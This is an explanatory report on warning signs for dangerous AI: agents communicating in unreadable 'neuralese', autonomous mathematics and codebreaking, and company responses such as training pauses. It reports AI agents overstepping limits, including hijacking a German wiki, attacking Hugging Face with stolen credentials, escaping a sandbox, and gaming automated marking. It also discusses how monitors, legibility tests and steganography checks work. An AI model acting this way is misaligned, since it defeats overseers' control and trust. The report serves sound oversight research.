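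Scribner points out that Smith didn't identify any agents that communicate in ways people cannot read, or say how common this is. Researchers have seen neuralese in controlled experiments. Smith also warned that models increasingly reason without writing down their steps, a separate development with better evidence.

| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model can reason in vectors | Meta demonstrated it in 2024 with a method called Coconut |
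| Agents can work together by passing vectors | Researchers demonstrated it in a study published in July 2026 |
| A leading company's model reasons partly in vectors | Press reports based on leaks describe this for OpenAI's Astra |
| Deployed agents send each other neuralese | Smith asserted it, without a public example |

The report about Astra covers reasoning inside one model, not how copies of it communicate with each other. According to *What is neuralese?*, the model appears to pass its vectors through some of its layers repeatedly, but still needs some written reasoning to think well. If this is right, people can read only part of Astra's reasoning.

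Neuralese between deployed agents is a prediction, but a reasonable one, since the method works in the laboratory. The lack of public examples is only modest reassurance, because a company that connected its agents this way would do so inside its own systems, where outsiders would see the finished work but not the messages.

For that reason it may be better to look at the design than to wait for messages. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring how much step-by-step thinking a system could do without putting it into readable text. The limit is low for an ordinary model, which has to write a token after each pass, and much higher for a model with a long internal loop. An assessor can work out this limit before training, from the planned architecture, training method and intended use, so a company could reject a design before spending money on it.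 The measure doesn't account for some later training choices that can make written reasoning more or less readable, so it wouldn't detect the kind of drift that affected R1-Zero.

### The German wiki and the Hugging Face attack

In two well-documented cases of agents coordinating without permission, they did it in text.

One group of OpenAI agents had a web research task that was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to post on DseWiki, a German programming wiki, and used it to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published by collusion.wiki, reports about 18,000 posts. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports more than 15,000 edits from May and June 2026. Some agents impersonated the site's moderators, and some noticed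 that its owner was deleting messages.

The public learned of this only after researchers came across the posts in late August. The researchers, whom Clark quotes in *Import AI 472*, think OpenAI found out much sooner, while the agents were still posting, and say activity fell sharply a day later.

The Hugging Face attack grew out of a test of hacking skill that OpenAI ran in July. Each agent had to use a specified flaw to break into a piece of software, but an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their improvised board in about five days. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that took part, about 700 joined the attack, mostly because they hoped to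 learn how the test's scoring worked.

The agents quickly organised themselves, assigning work, vetoing each other's plans and setting up mailboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign important messages cryptographically. The signatures showed who had written a message but did not hide its contents.

The agents wrote their messages in clipped English, full of abbreviations and technical terms. The first message on the main board asked for ideas about a bug with "no consumer", meaning that no other part of the program used the bug's output. Wijk and colleagues thought this would be hard to understand in isolation, but other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. They may have shared enough context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The agents' private reasoning was also clipped, but its meaning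 was often clear. For example, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," where "HF" stands for Hugging Face.

A specialist with enough context could therefore read both sets of messages, and a tripwire on unreadable language would have missed the coordination. In the Hugging Face case, the messages were on OpenAI's own systems. Agents had been using boards there before the attack, and their heavy traffic caused an outage that prompted a security investigation on 5 July. OpenAI wiped the old board on 6 July, but agents were writing to each other again by 8 July.

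The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files. At 15 seconds each, one person could have read them all in about 260 hours, or 33 people in a working day. The agents' full transcripts would take far longer to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 of them, many running to millions of tokens. If the average was three million, one person would need about a century of full-time reading.

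A tripwire for any communication between these agents would have worked better than one for unreadable language. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, so any message between them was a warning sign, regardless of its content or clarity. Nobody would have to interpret the messages to apply this test. It would also raise few false alarms, because agents that are supposed to be isolated have no legitimate reason to write to each other.

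The channel test doesn't help with agents that are allowed to talk. Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a bulletin board, private messages and a shared library, and set them 71 mathematics problems, as Clark describes. After they solved 37 properly, one agent found a flaw in the automatic marking. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34 by exploiting it. About a quarter of the agents refused to cheat and raised the alarm, some on the public board and some through a bug-reporting channel, which nobody was monitoring in real time. DeepMind's researchers recommend giving agents open channels that people can audit. This makes sense only if a person or a reliable tool is reading the channels.

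### A measure of legibility

"Language people can't read" is too vague for a tripwire. A more usable definition is the share of sampled messages whose meaning an independent reader can recover well enough to predict what the agents do next. It borrows the idea behind *Translating Neuralese*, that a message's meaning lies in what it leads the listener to believe, and checks it against the log. A test could work like this:

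1. Draw a random sample of messages. Leave out attached files, which call for a decoder.
2. Give each message to someone who didn't build the system, with the messages that came before it and a glossary.
3. Offer the reader four possible next actions. One is what the recipient really did, and the others are plausible actions from elsewhere in the log.
4. Count how often the reader picks the right one.

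To help interpret the score, readers should also take the test without the message, because the context may give away the answer. A fresh copy of the agents' own model should take it with the message, to show how much there was to understand.

Here are invented results for 200 messages from each of two teams of agents. The first team runs a data centre and uses a lot of jargon. The second has developed a private code.

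| Who predicts, and with what | Data-centre team | Private-code team |
|---|---|---|
| Person with context and glossary, but no message | 40% | 41% |
| Person with the message alone | 45% | 42% |
| Person with message, context and glossary | 78% | 46% |
| Copy of the agents' model with message, context and glossary | 84% | 85% |

An inspector who handed out bare messages would get 45% and 42%, and would think that the teams were equally unreadable. With context and a glossary, the difference is obvious. For the data-centre team, the message raises a person's score by 38 points and the model's by 44, so the person recovers about 86% of the useful information. For the other team the gains are 5 points and 44, so the person recovers about 11%. As a formula:

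share recovered = (person with message − person without) ÷ (model with message − person without)

If the model scores barely higher with the message than a person does without it, the message probably contains little useful information. Facebook's bots might have produced this result. Low human scores would then mean that the agents' messages were largely meaningless, which is a fault but does not make them secret communication.

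Jargon matters because it is so common. Suppose an inspector tests 1,000 teams of agents with the alarm set at 70%, and 20 teams use a private code while 294 others use heavy jargon. If a test with bare messages flags all 314 of these teams, 6% of the alarms are real. If a test with context and a glossary flags 19 of the teams using a code and 15 of those using jargon, 56% of its 34 alarms are real. The second test takes more of the readers' time, but the inspector has 279 fewer harmless teams to investigate.

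The choice of sample also matters for the Hugging Face board. Agents used it to share files, and about 1.05 million of its 1.2 million entries were file fragments. About 87% of a random sample of raw entries would therefore have looked like gibberish, which a careless inspector would have reported as an alien language. Wijk and colleagues decoded about three quarters of the files they identified, and the rest were mostly damaged or incomplete.

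A score of 78% on 200 messages has a margin of error of about six points either way, so small changes could be due to chance. A steady fall over several months is more informative than any single score, because it shows that the agents' language is becoming harder for people to read.

Steganography can defeat this test. A reader may correctly predict that an agent will file a report next but miss a hidden plan for Thursday in the same message. One way to look for hidden signals is to have an unrelated model reword the messages before delivery, keeping names and figures the same. If the agents then coordinate much worse, the exact wording probably carried information that readers couldn't see.

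Choosing who reads the messages is harder. Nobody will pay people to study the context of millions of messages, so AI systems will do most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and found them often unreliable. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-looking description. The AI analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive, although the analyst could read every word. It would be safer to use a model from another company and have people repeat part of the test to check its scores.

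### What readable messages cost

The case for letting agents compress their messages is stronger than it was in 2017. In the July 2026 study that Scribner cites, experimental agents that communicated without words finished their tasks four times faster than agents using text and generated 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens. In the best result, they were also 14.6% more accurate.

Generating text takes time because a model has to run again for every token, but sending the finished text takes almost none. A code like GibberLink's therefore saves little time between agents that already exchange text. Passing vectors avoids much of the generation and keeps details that the model would lose by choosing words. People similarly develop shorthand for air traffic control or surgery, which is not generally considered sinister.

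But vectors have practical drawbacks even for a company that doesn't care about oversight. Only the model that produced them, or one that engineers have fitted to it, can use them, so they suit copies of one model better than agents from different companies. An engineer investigating a failed project would have no conversation to read. And a fourfold gain on benchmark tasks may shrink on real work, where agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to run.

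Agents can get much of the saving and stay legible by sending shorter messages in a fixed format, with a public glossary. The legibility test would show whether people can still follow them. DeepSeek's experience with R1 suggests that making reasoning readable need not reduce performance much. Where vectors offer a large gain over text, a developer could run the task once with each and compare the results, or allow vectors only for narrow jobs such as searching documents, where a person can check the output.

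A rule against vector links is also easier to enforce than a minimum legibility score, because an auditor can see from the software whether such a link exists. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI already forbids its models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. The rule puts Microsoft at little disadvantage as long as text works nearly as well. But if the fourfold speed-up holds for real work, a company whose agents communicate in text will take four times as long to do the same work as a rival whose agents use vectors.

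## Autonomous mathematics as a warning sign

Schmidt never explained why he put mathematics on his list, but other people have given three reasons for treating it as a warning. Mathematical skill may reflect general reasoning ability, so a system that proves hard theorems may soon do other hard work, including AI research. Some mathematical results are dangerous in themselves, especially those that break encryption. And AI may produce proofs faster than people can understand them, which would weaken oversight much as unreadable messages do.

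### Two early alarms

The best-known early alarm about AI and mathematics became public on 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity, and connected the letter with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). With a lot of computing power, the new model could solve certain mathematics problems, but only at the level of grade-school students.

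The original Reuters report is more guarded than most retellings. Reuters hadn't seen the letter, couldn't verify what Q* could do, and described the letter as one item on a longer list of the board's grievances. The Verge soon cited a source who said the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. The story of staff alarm therefore rests on anonymous sources who contradict each other.

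The researchers still had a sensible reason to be impressed, because a company can train a model on mathematics by rewarding correct answers. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's "Strawberry" project, which aimed at better reasoning, had earlier been called Q*. That September OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. If Q* led to o1, the researchers had noticed an early form of the method behind the mathematics of 2026. They would then have been right about the capability, but not necessarily about the threat to humanity.

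The other early test was a wager between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2021 they were arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps, and they wanted a test that would come soon. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students. Christiano recorded the terms in a February 2022 LessWrong post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that, in any year up to 2025, an AI built before the contest could win gold, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem below 4%.

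Both of them thought gold was unlikely, which retellings tend to leave out. As djbinder (2026) recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in mid-2025. Each solved five of the six problems but failed the last, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rules.

If we take the 8% and 16% estimates at face value, gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. Someone undecided between them should have moved to about 67% for Yudkowsky when an AI won gold, but only to about 52% for Christiano if none had. The result is modest evidence about the speed of progress, and the wager did not address whether an AI that can win gold is dangerous.

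### Degrees of autonomy

People use "autonomous mathematics" for arrangements that leave very different amounts of work to the AI:

1. A person guides the proof, suggesting lines of attack and dropping the ones that fail.
2. A person only poses the problem. The AI gets the statement and returns a proof.
3. The AI chooses the problem. It gets a field, or nothing at all, and decides which question is worth answering.
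4. The AI builds new theory, meaning concepts that other people go on to use for questions the AI wasn't working on.

The last of these concerns the depth of the work as well as who directs it, so it doesn't fit neatly as the next level above the others. An AI could come up with a deep new concept while a mathematician guides every step.

Here is how the main results of late 2026 came about.

| Result | How it came about | Degree of autonomy |
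|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture (6 October) | An internal OpenAI model proved it, in a release where almost every result came from one agent and one prompt | Probably: a person only poses the problem |
| Riemann hypothesis (20 November) | Levent Alpöge worked on it with Claude for months | A person guides the proof |
| VP ≠ VNP (23 November) | Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and put the proof into Lean | A person only poses the problem |
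| Exotic four-dimensional spheres (4 December) | An internal OpenAI model found them | Provisionally: a person only poses the problem |

The most famous result is therefore the least autonomous. In his announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he steered the work towards a situation resembling a simpler case, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Their timeline of advances runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with a result that OpenAI had just released. The proof needed an expert who knew which of many ideas to combine, and it isn't clear that Claude would have found it from the statement alone.

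VP ≠ VNP is a better example of an AI working alone. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas differ only in their minus signs, but for large tables the permanent seems to take vastly more work to compute than the determinant, which stays fairly easy. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no formula-like sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size, n. Claude proved that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Later the same day, OpenAI published a proof of a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been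 drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Anthropic's 70-page paper names Claude as its only author. Faisal (2026) writes in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that the company's researchers helped improve the presentation.

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is impractically hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that OpenAI's proof relies on a completely new kind of code. She described this as "some alien craziness" in messages that her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. If mathematicians find other uses for that code, the proof will have contributed to building theory, even though a person posed the problem.

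OpenAI says that almost every result came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Outsiders can't check this for most of the results, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten. The missing prompts matter because a prompt that only states the problem is very different from one that also hints at the method.

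The exotic spheres are spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Their existence disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) credits six papers to an internal OpenAI model. This credit alone doesn't show how much people directed the model, so the placement in the table could change.

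It will get harder to tell what people contributed to a proof and what the AI did. Epoch AI runs *open problems*, a benchmark of unsolved questions. It counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas unambiguously came from AI, and it relies heavily on what the authors report. In one case an author said it would probably be impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning, so Epoch didn't count the solution. A company could get firmer evidence by running the problem again before publication, giving a fresh copy of the model only the statement and the earlier literature. If the copy also finds a proof, the person's guidance wasn't necessary.

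None of the four results shows an AI choosing its own problem. People had posed all of these questions years or centuries earlier, and many mathematicians had already said they mattered.

### Thousands of attempts and a count of the famous problems

OpenAI's October release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had attempted, so the model made progress on about one in eleven. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. At the time, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics.

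The results were also cheap. They took an average of about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Including failed attempts, and assuming they cost as much as successful ones, each of the 372 results cost about $1,000 to $11,000. A few, including the most important result in number theory, didn't come from the standard procedure and probably cost far more.

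The public can do this too, on a smaller scale. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026), a mathematician at Ohio State University, describes giving a public model such as Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra a link to a less famous open problem, adding some encouragement and waiting an hour or two. Anderson adds that even the encouragement isn't necessary.

djbinder put a number on the change in early December. The analysis ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, took the top 100 and found that 32 had fallen in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent pace is about 16 times the old record.

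Mentions measure how much mathematicians talk about a problem, not how hard it is, and ranking by them favours old problems with memorable names. But nobody could have chosen the list to flatter AI, since the papers came first. The ranking also provides some evidence against the common suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade. The count doesn't measure autonomy, though, because a problem solved with months of expert guidance counts as much as one solved from a single prompt.

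### Whether the skill carries over

Yudkowsky immediately took the Riemann proof as a warning. He called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the sign of dangerously advanced AI, and compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. People would worry that the company's equipment could enrich the uranium further, to the 90% needed for weapons, even though the announcement wouldn't mean that it had a bomb. In the fuller text that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

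His point about the canary is doubtful. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it, as Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The danger in that story comes from the AI pursuing its goal without limits, and almost any difficult goal would have illustrated it. No one in the published selection from Wood's 2023 survey named mathematics as a canary either. The argument about training methods is stronger because it doesn't depend on the Riemann example.

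The main objection to using mathematics as a warning sign is that it is unusually easy for models to practise. A proof checker can grade millions of attempts without a person reading any of them. Models can't practise coups this way, because nobody can stage thousands of them and reward the ones that succeed. Williams thinks models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

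Some dangerous work, however, also has a reliable check. A codebreaker knows that an attack works when the message becomes readable, and a hacker knows when a break-in has succeeded. AI research has such checks for some of its results, but not for a model's honesty. Making a biological weapon is less like mathematics, because experiments are slow and their results can be ambiguous. The objection therefore applies much more to some dangers than to others, and least to hacking.

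There is good evidence of transfer to physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Graders first marked several correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. But the calculations were well defined and had final answers to compare, so much of the work was mathematics about physical objects. Choosing which calculation to do, or noticing that a theory is the wrong one for an experiment, would be more distant transfer.

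In AI research, models have performed as we would expect if the objection were right. They did well on TasteVal, where each experiment returned a result, and poorly on TASTE, where they had no such feedback.

Mathematics could be a useful proxy for general ability even if practising proofs didn't make a model better at anything else. Pachocki connected OpenAI's groundbreaking mathematics with a particular level of pretraining loss, and a model that predicts text better tends to improve at many things. The mathematical results are therefore hard to dismiss as a narrow trick, but they add little for someone who already has the loss figures.

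Mathematical skill also doesn't show how a system will behave. The Google DeepMind agents that exploited a flaw in automatic marking got a perfect final score, although 48% of their solutions were worthless. Like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, they cheated on problems they hadn't managed to solve. What a system does when it can't solve a problem may therefore be a better warning sign than whether it can. This is easy to test by mixing impossible problems with solvable ones and counting how often the system cheats instead of reporting that it is stuck.

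### Codebreaking as a direct danger

Unlike most mathematical results, a new way to break a code can do harm as soon as someone uses it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of results about lattice cryptography that an internal Claude model had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the security of lattice systems depends on certain points being hard to find. Governments are adopting these systems because they expect them to withstand quantum computers, which would break much of today's encryption. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that one of the papers describes a new attack, that the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, and that the proofs are machine-checked in Lean.

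The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, which have extra regularity that makes them more efficient to use. It runs in quasi-polynomial time. This means that the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, n, but much more slowly than it would for an exponential attack. For a sense of the scale, suppose that n is 1,024:

- n³, a typical polynomial, is 2^30, or about a billion steps.
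- n^(log₂ n), a typical quasi-polynomial, is 2^100 steps.
- 2^n, an exponential, is 2^1024 steps.

These figures illustrate the rates of growth, not the amount of computation this particular attack needs. Cryptographers took the attack seriously, although nobody can carry it out, because 2^100 is vastly smaller than 2^1024 and a later improvement might close much of the remaining gap to a practical attack.

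A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. On 3 December NIST, the US standards agency, said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

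The published results therefore show little direct danger so far, but they are probably a poor guide to the total danger. Someone who finds a way to break encryption that people rely on has good reason to keep the method secret until that encryption can be replaced. Britain's cybersecurity agency said that Anthropic's papers were separate from unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Those discoveries led US officials that week to urge people to replace that cryptography sooner, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

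On 27 November, before any of this was public, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that AI companies would soon release a theoretical breakthrough that endangered no deployed system. He also took rumours of worse discoveries seriously, because enough earlier rumours had proved correct and he thought it would be "astonishing" luck if every current protocol survived superhuman AI mathematicians.

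Codebreaking meets Karnofsky's criteria far better than mathematics in general. The threat is clear, replacing encryption across an economy takes years, and the potential damage is very high. Testers could also build a good limit evaluation by giving a model versions of real systems weakened by shorter keys and recording the longest key it can break with a fixed amount of computing. A steady rise in that length would provide some warning before the full-strength system fell. But a single new idea might break every key length at once, so testers should also ask the model to look for new methods. The tripwire could then be an attack that would break a standard in use, at its recommended key length, for a price a government could afford. Neither a proof of the Riemann hypothesis nor the lattice attack would set it off.

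### Proofs that people have not understood

Alpöge released the Riemann proof only as Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), which collects reactions from mathematicians, reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within a day people knew the theorem was true, but hardly anyone could explain why.

A proof checker supports that kind of confidence only if people ask the right questions about the code. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four: whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and no other, and whether it relies on a bug in the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on all four. Volunteers compared the statement with an existing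 definition that experts had vetted, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

Other announcements have matched their Lean code less well. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any program must solve certain puzzles. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one it announced, and that AI models, not a mechanical check, compared Anthropic's printed and formal versions. Torres also cites researchers who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not match the written one. Lean verifies only the formal statement, so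 a drafter who wants a tripwire to respond to a particular theorem should require all of Buzzard's checks, starting with the wording of the statement.

Understanding takes longer, and how much longer varies widely. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that by 19 October human experts had unpacked the October release's proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. That took at most 13 days. Moshkovitz, by contrast, found the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture impossible to read without AI help. She asked Astra for a sensible statement of one key component, and it assembled one from claims scattered across the paper.

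The full Riemann proof lies somewhere in between. Two days after the announcement, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems. His page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright. Anthropic's shortened version of the proof is easier to study but is still only code. Torres notes that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

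In pure mathematics, this delay deprives people of benefits more than it endangers them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but was sure that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for them, some practical. He saw this as another reason to keep human understanding at the centre. Nobody is harmed in the meantime, because the checker guarantees that the theorem is true whether or not anyone has followed the argument.

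AI research has no such guarantee. A company that gets used to accepting results its staff can't explain may also accept a new training method they can't explain, even though a good test score doesn't rule out a hidden fault. The useful measure is therefore the delay between a result passing its checks and an expert being able to explain it to colleagues. Mathematics is a convenient place to measure this delay, since researchers know exactly when a proof passed. If the delay grew across results of similar length and importance, that would suggest people are falling behind. No trend is visible yet, because there are only a handful of cases and experts can start with the easiest proofs.

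### After the crossing

A tripwire set at the solution of a famous problem would have given very little warning. Earlier in 2026, AI had solved no problems in the two hardest categories of Epoch's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Williams reports that skilled forecasters later gave only a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, would be solved before the end of the year. A week before the Riemann proof, forecasts on Metaculus still put the next solution in about 2035, and in July they had put it in the 2040s. These misses are good evidence that people underestimate the speed of AI progress, which matters to anyone setting an alarm threshold, but they aren't evidence that the system behind the proof is dangerous.

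Public models can now solve open problems when given a link to them, so this ability has lost most of its value as a warning sign. In the invented example used earlier, 5% of systems are dangerous. Suppose that all the dangerous systems and 95% of the safe ones can solve open problems that a person poses. Seeing a system do this then raises the chance that it is dangerous from 5% to about 5.2%. A tripwire based on this ability would go off constantly, and people would learn to ignore it.

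An AI that chose good problems and built theory around them would still be strong evidence against the view that models excel only where a machine can check their work. A proof checker can't grade the choice of a question, so a company can't train this ability simply by rewarding correct proofs. Choosing worthwhile questions is also the part of AI research that people still do.

To test for it, researchers could give a system the literature in one field up to a fixed date and ask for ten questions worth pursuing, with a reason for each. Experts would then rank them alongside ten questions from working mathematicians, without knowing which came from the AI. It would be better evidence if mathematicians were using the AI's ideas a year or two later, but by then the system would be long out of date. The ranking is quicker but less reliable, because experts often disagree about such proposals,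 as they did in TASTE. A good score would justify a closer look at what else the system can do, but it would be too weak a reason to stop anyone's work.

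## What should happen when a tripwire is crossed

A tripwire needs someone to watch for a crossing, someone with authority to act, a deadline, and a response that suits the warning sign. Stopping the system can be the slow part, as it was in an incident at OpenAI. On 20 September 2026, an agent training on a search task in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but they ended the training run only after two and a half hours.

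OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the central system fails. A company with such a system will spend nearly all of its response time deciding whether to use it.

An escape calls for a decision within minutes. Schmidt's three signs develop over weeks or months, so the people in charge have time to think but also to stall. If the deadline passes without a decision, the work should stop by default, because otherwise the company gains by delaying.

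### Responses from mildest to strongest

| Response | What it buys | What it costs | Signs it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify government | Officials can prepare before the public is exposed | Little, apart from the risk of leaks | Self-improvement, and mathematics that breaks codes |
| Outside testing | A judgement from people with no stake in the answer | Staff time and access to company secrets | All three |
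| Tighter security | Protection against theft and escape | Slower research and years of preparation | Self-improvement |
| Limits on internal use | The model stays out of the riskiest work | Some of the productivity the model was built to provide | Self-improvement and private languages |
| Waiting period | Time to test a model before it helps build the next one | Part of the company's lead | Self-improvement |
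| Halt to training | The model gets no more capable while people investigate | Delayed products and more of the lead | Self-improvement that people no longer understand |
| Shutdown | An end to harm already under way | All the system's useful work | None of the signs alone, only a system that is out of control |

Notifying the government takes so little effort that even a weak sign that a tripwire has been crossed justifies it, but it achieves little if the government can't act on what it learns. Notification is most valuable when the tripwire concerns codebreaking, because replacing encryption takes so long.

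Outside testing is the natural response to an AI that chooses good mathematical questions, since that sign justifies only a closer look. It also suits AIs that develop private languages, because a company's own staff may have grown used to jargon that nobody else can follow. But the testers need real access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants every leading AI company to give resident evaluators roughly the access that employees have, and he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has already begun working with some.

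If agents use a language that people can't read, the obvious limit on internal use is to close the channel or make the agents write in plain text. That lets people see what the agents are doing again, and it is far less disruptive than Schmidt's remedy of unplugging them. For self-improvement, the equivalent is to let a model keep writing code but bar it from choosing experiments or training data for its successor.

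A halt to training is much less drastic than a shutdown. OpenAI's September pause covered training, evaluation and any internal use of its newest models with tools, but ChatGPT and the company's public API kept running, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Customers noticed nothing, which makes such a halt easier to order and repeat.

### What companies have done, and what prompted it

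OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026. For about two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, gives two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence that the coming Astra model might meet the company's critical threshold for hacking. Liu (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some of the paused training had resumed by the announcement, but the largest planned run was still on hold.

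A capability threshold did contribute to a halt in this case, but the capability was hacking. Constantin reports that the model that escaped had no monitor because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed.

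The September pause followed the sandbox escape and lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI abandoned the affected training run instead of restarting it, even though the run already penalised escapes of this kind. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The condition is sensible, but OpenAI alone judged whether it had been met.

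Liu describes users asking what evidence could show outsiders that a pause had done its job. Some suspected that a company might use "paused for safety" to explain away a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell the difference, which is a good reason to have a resident evaluator confirm both the reason for a pause and the grounds for ending it.

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. The company had told investors on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for accelerated AI research. The timing suggests that meeting the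 threshold may have contributed to the delay, but Amodei doesn't mention it in his explanation.

His other measure explicitly targets self-improvement. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

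More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked for something similar in July. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

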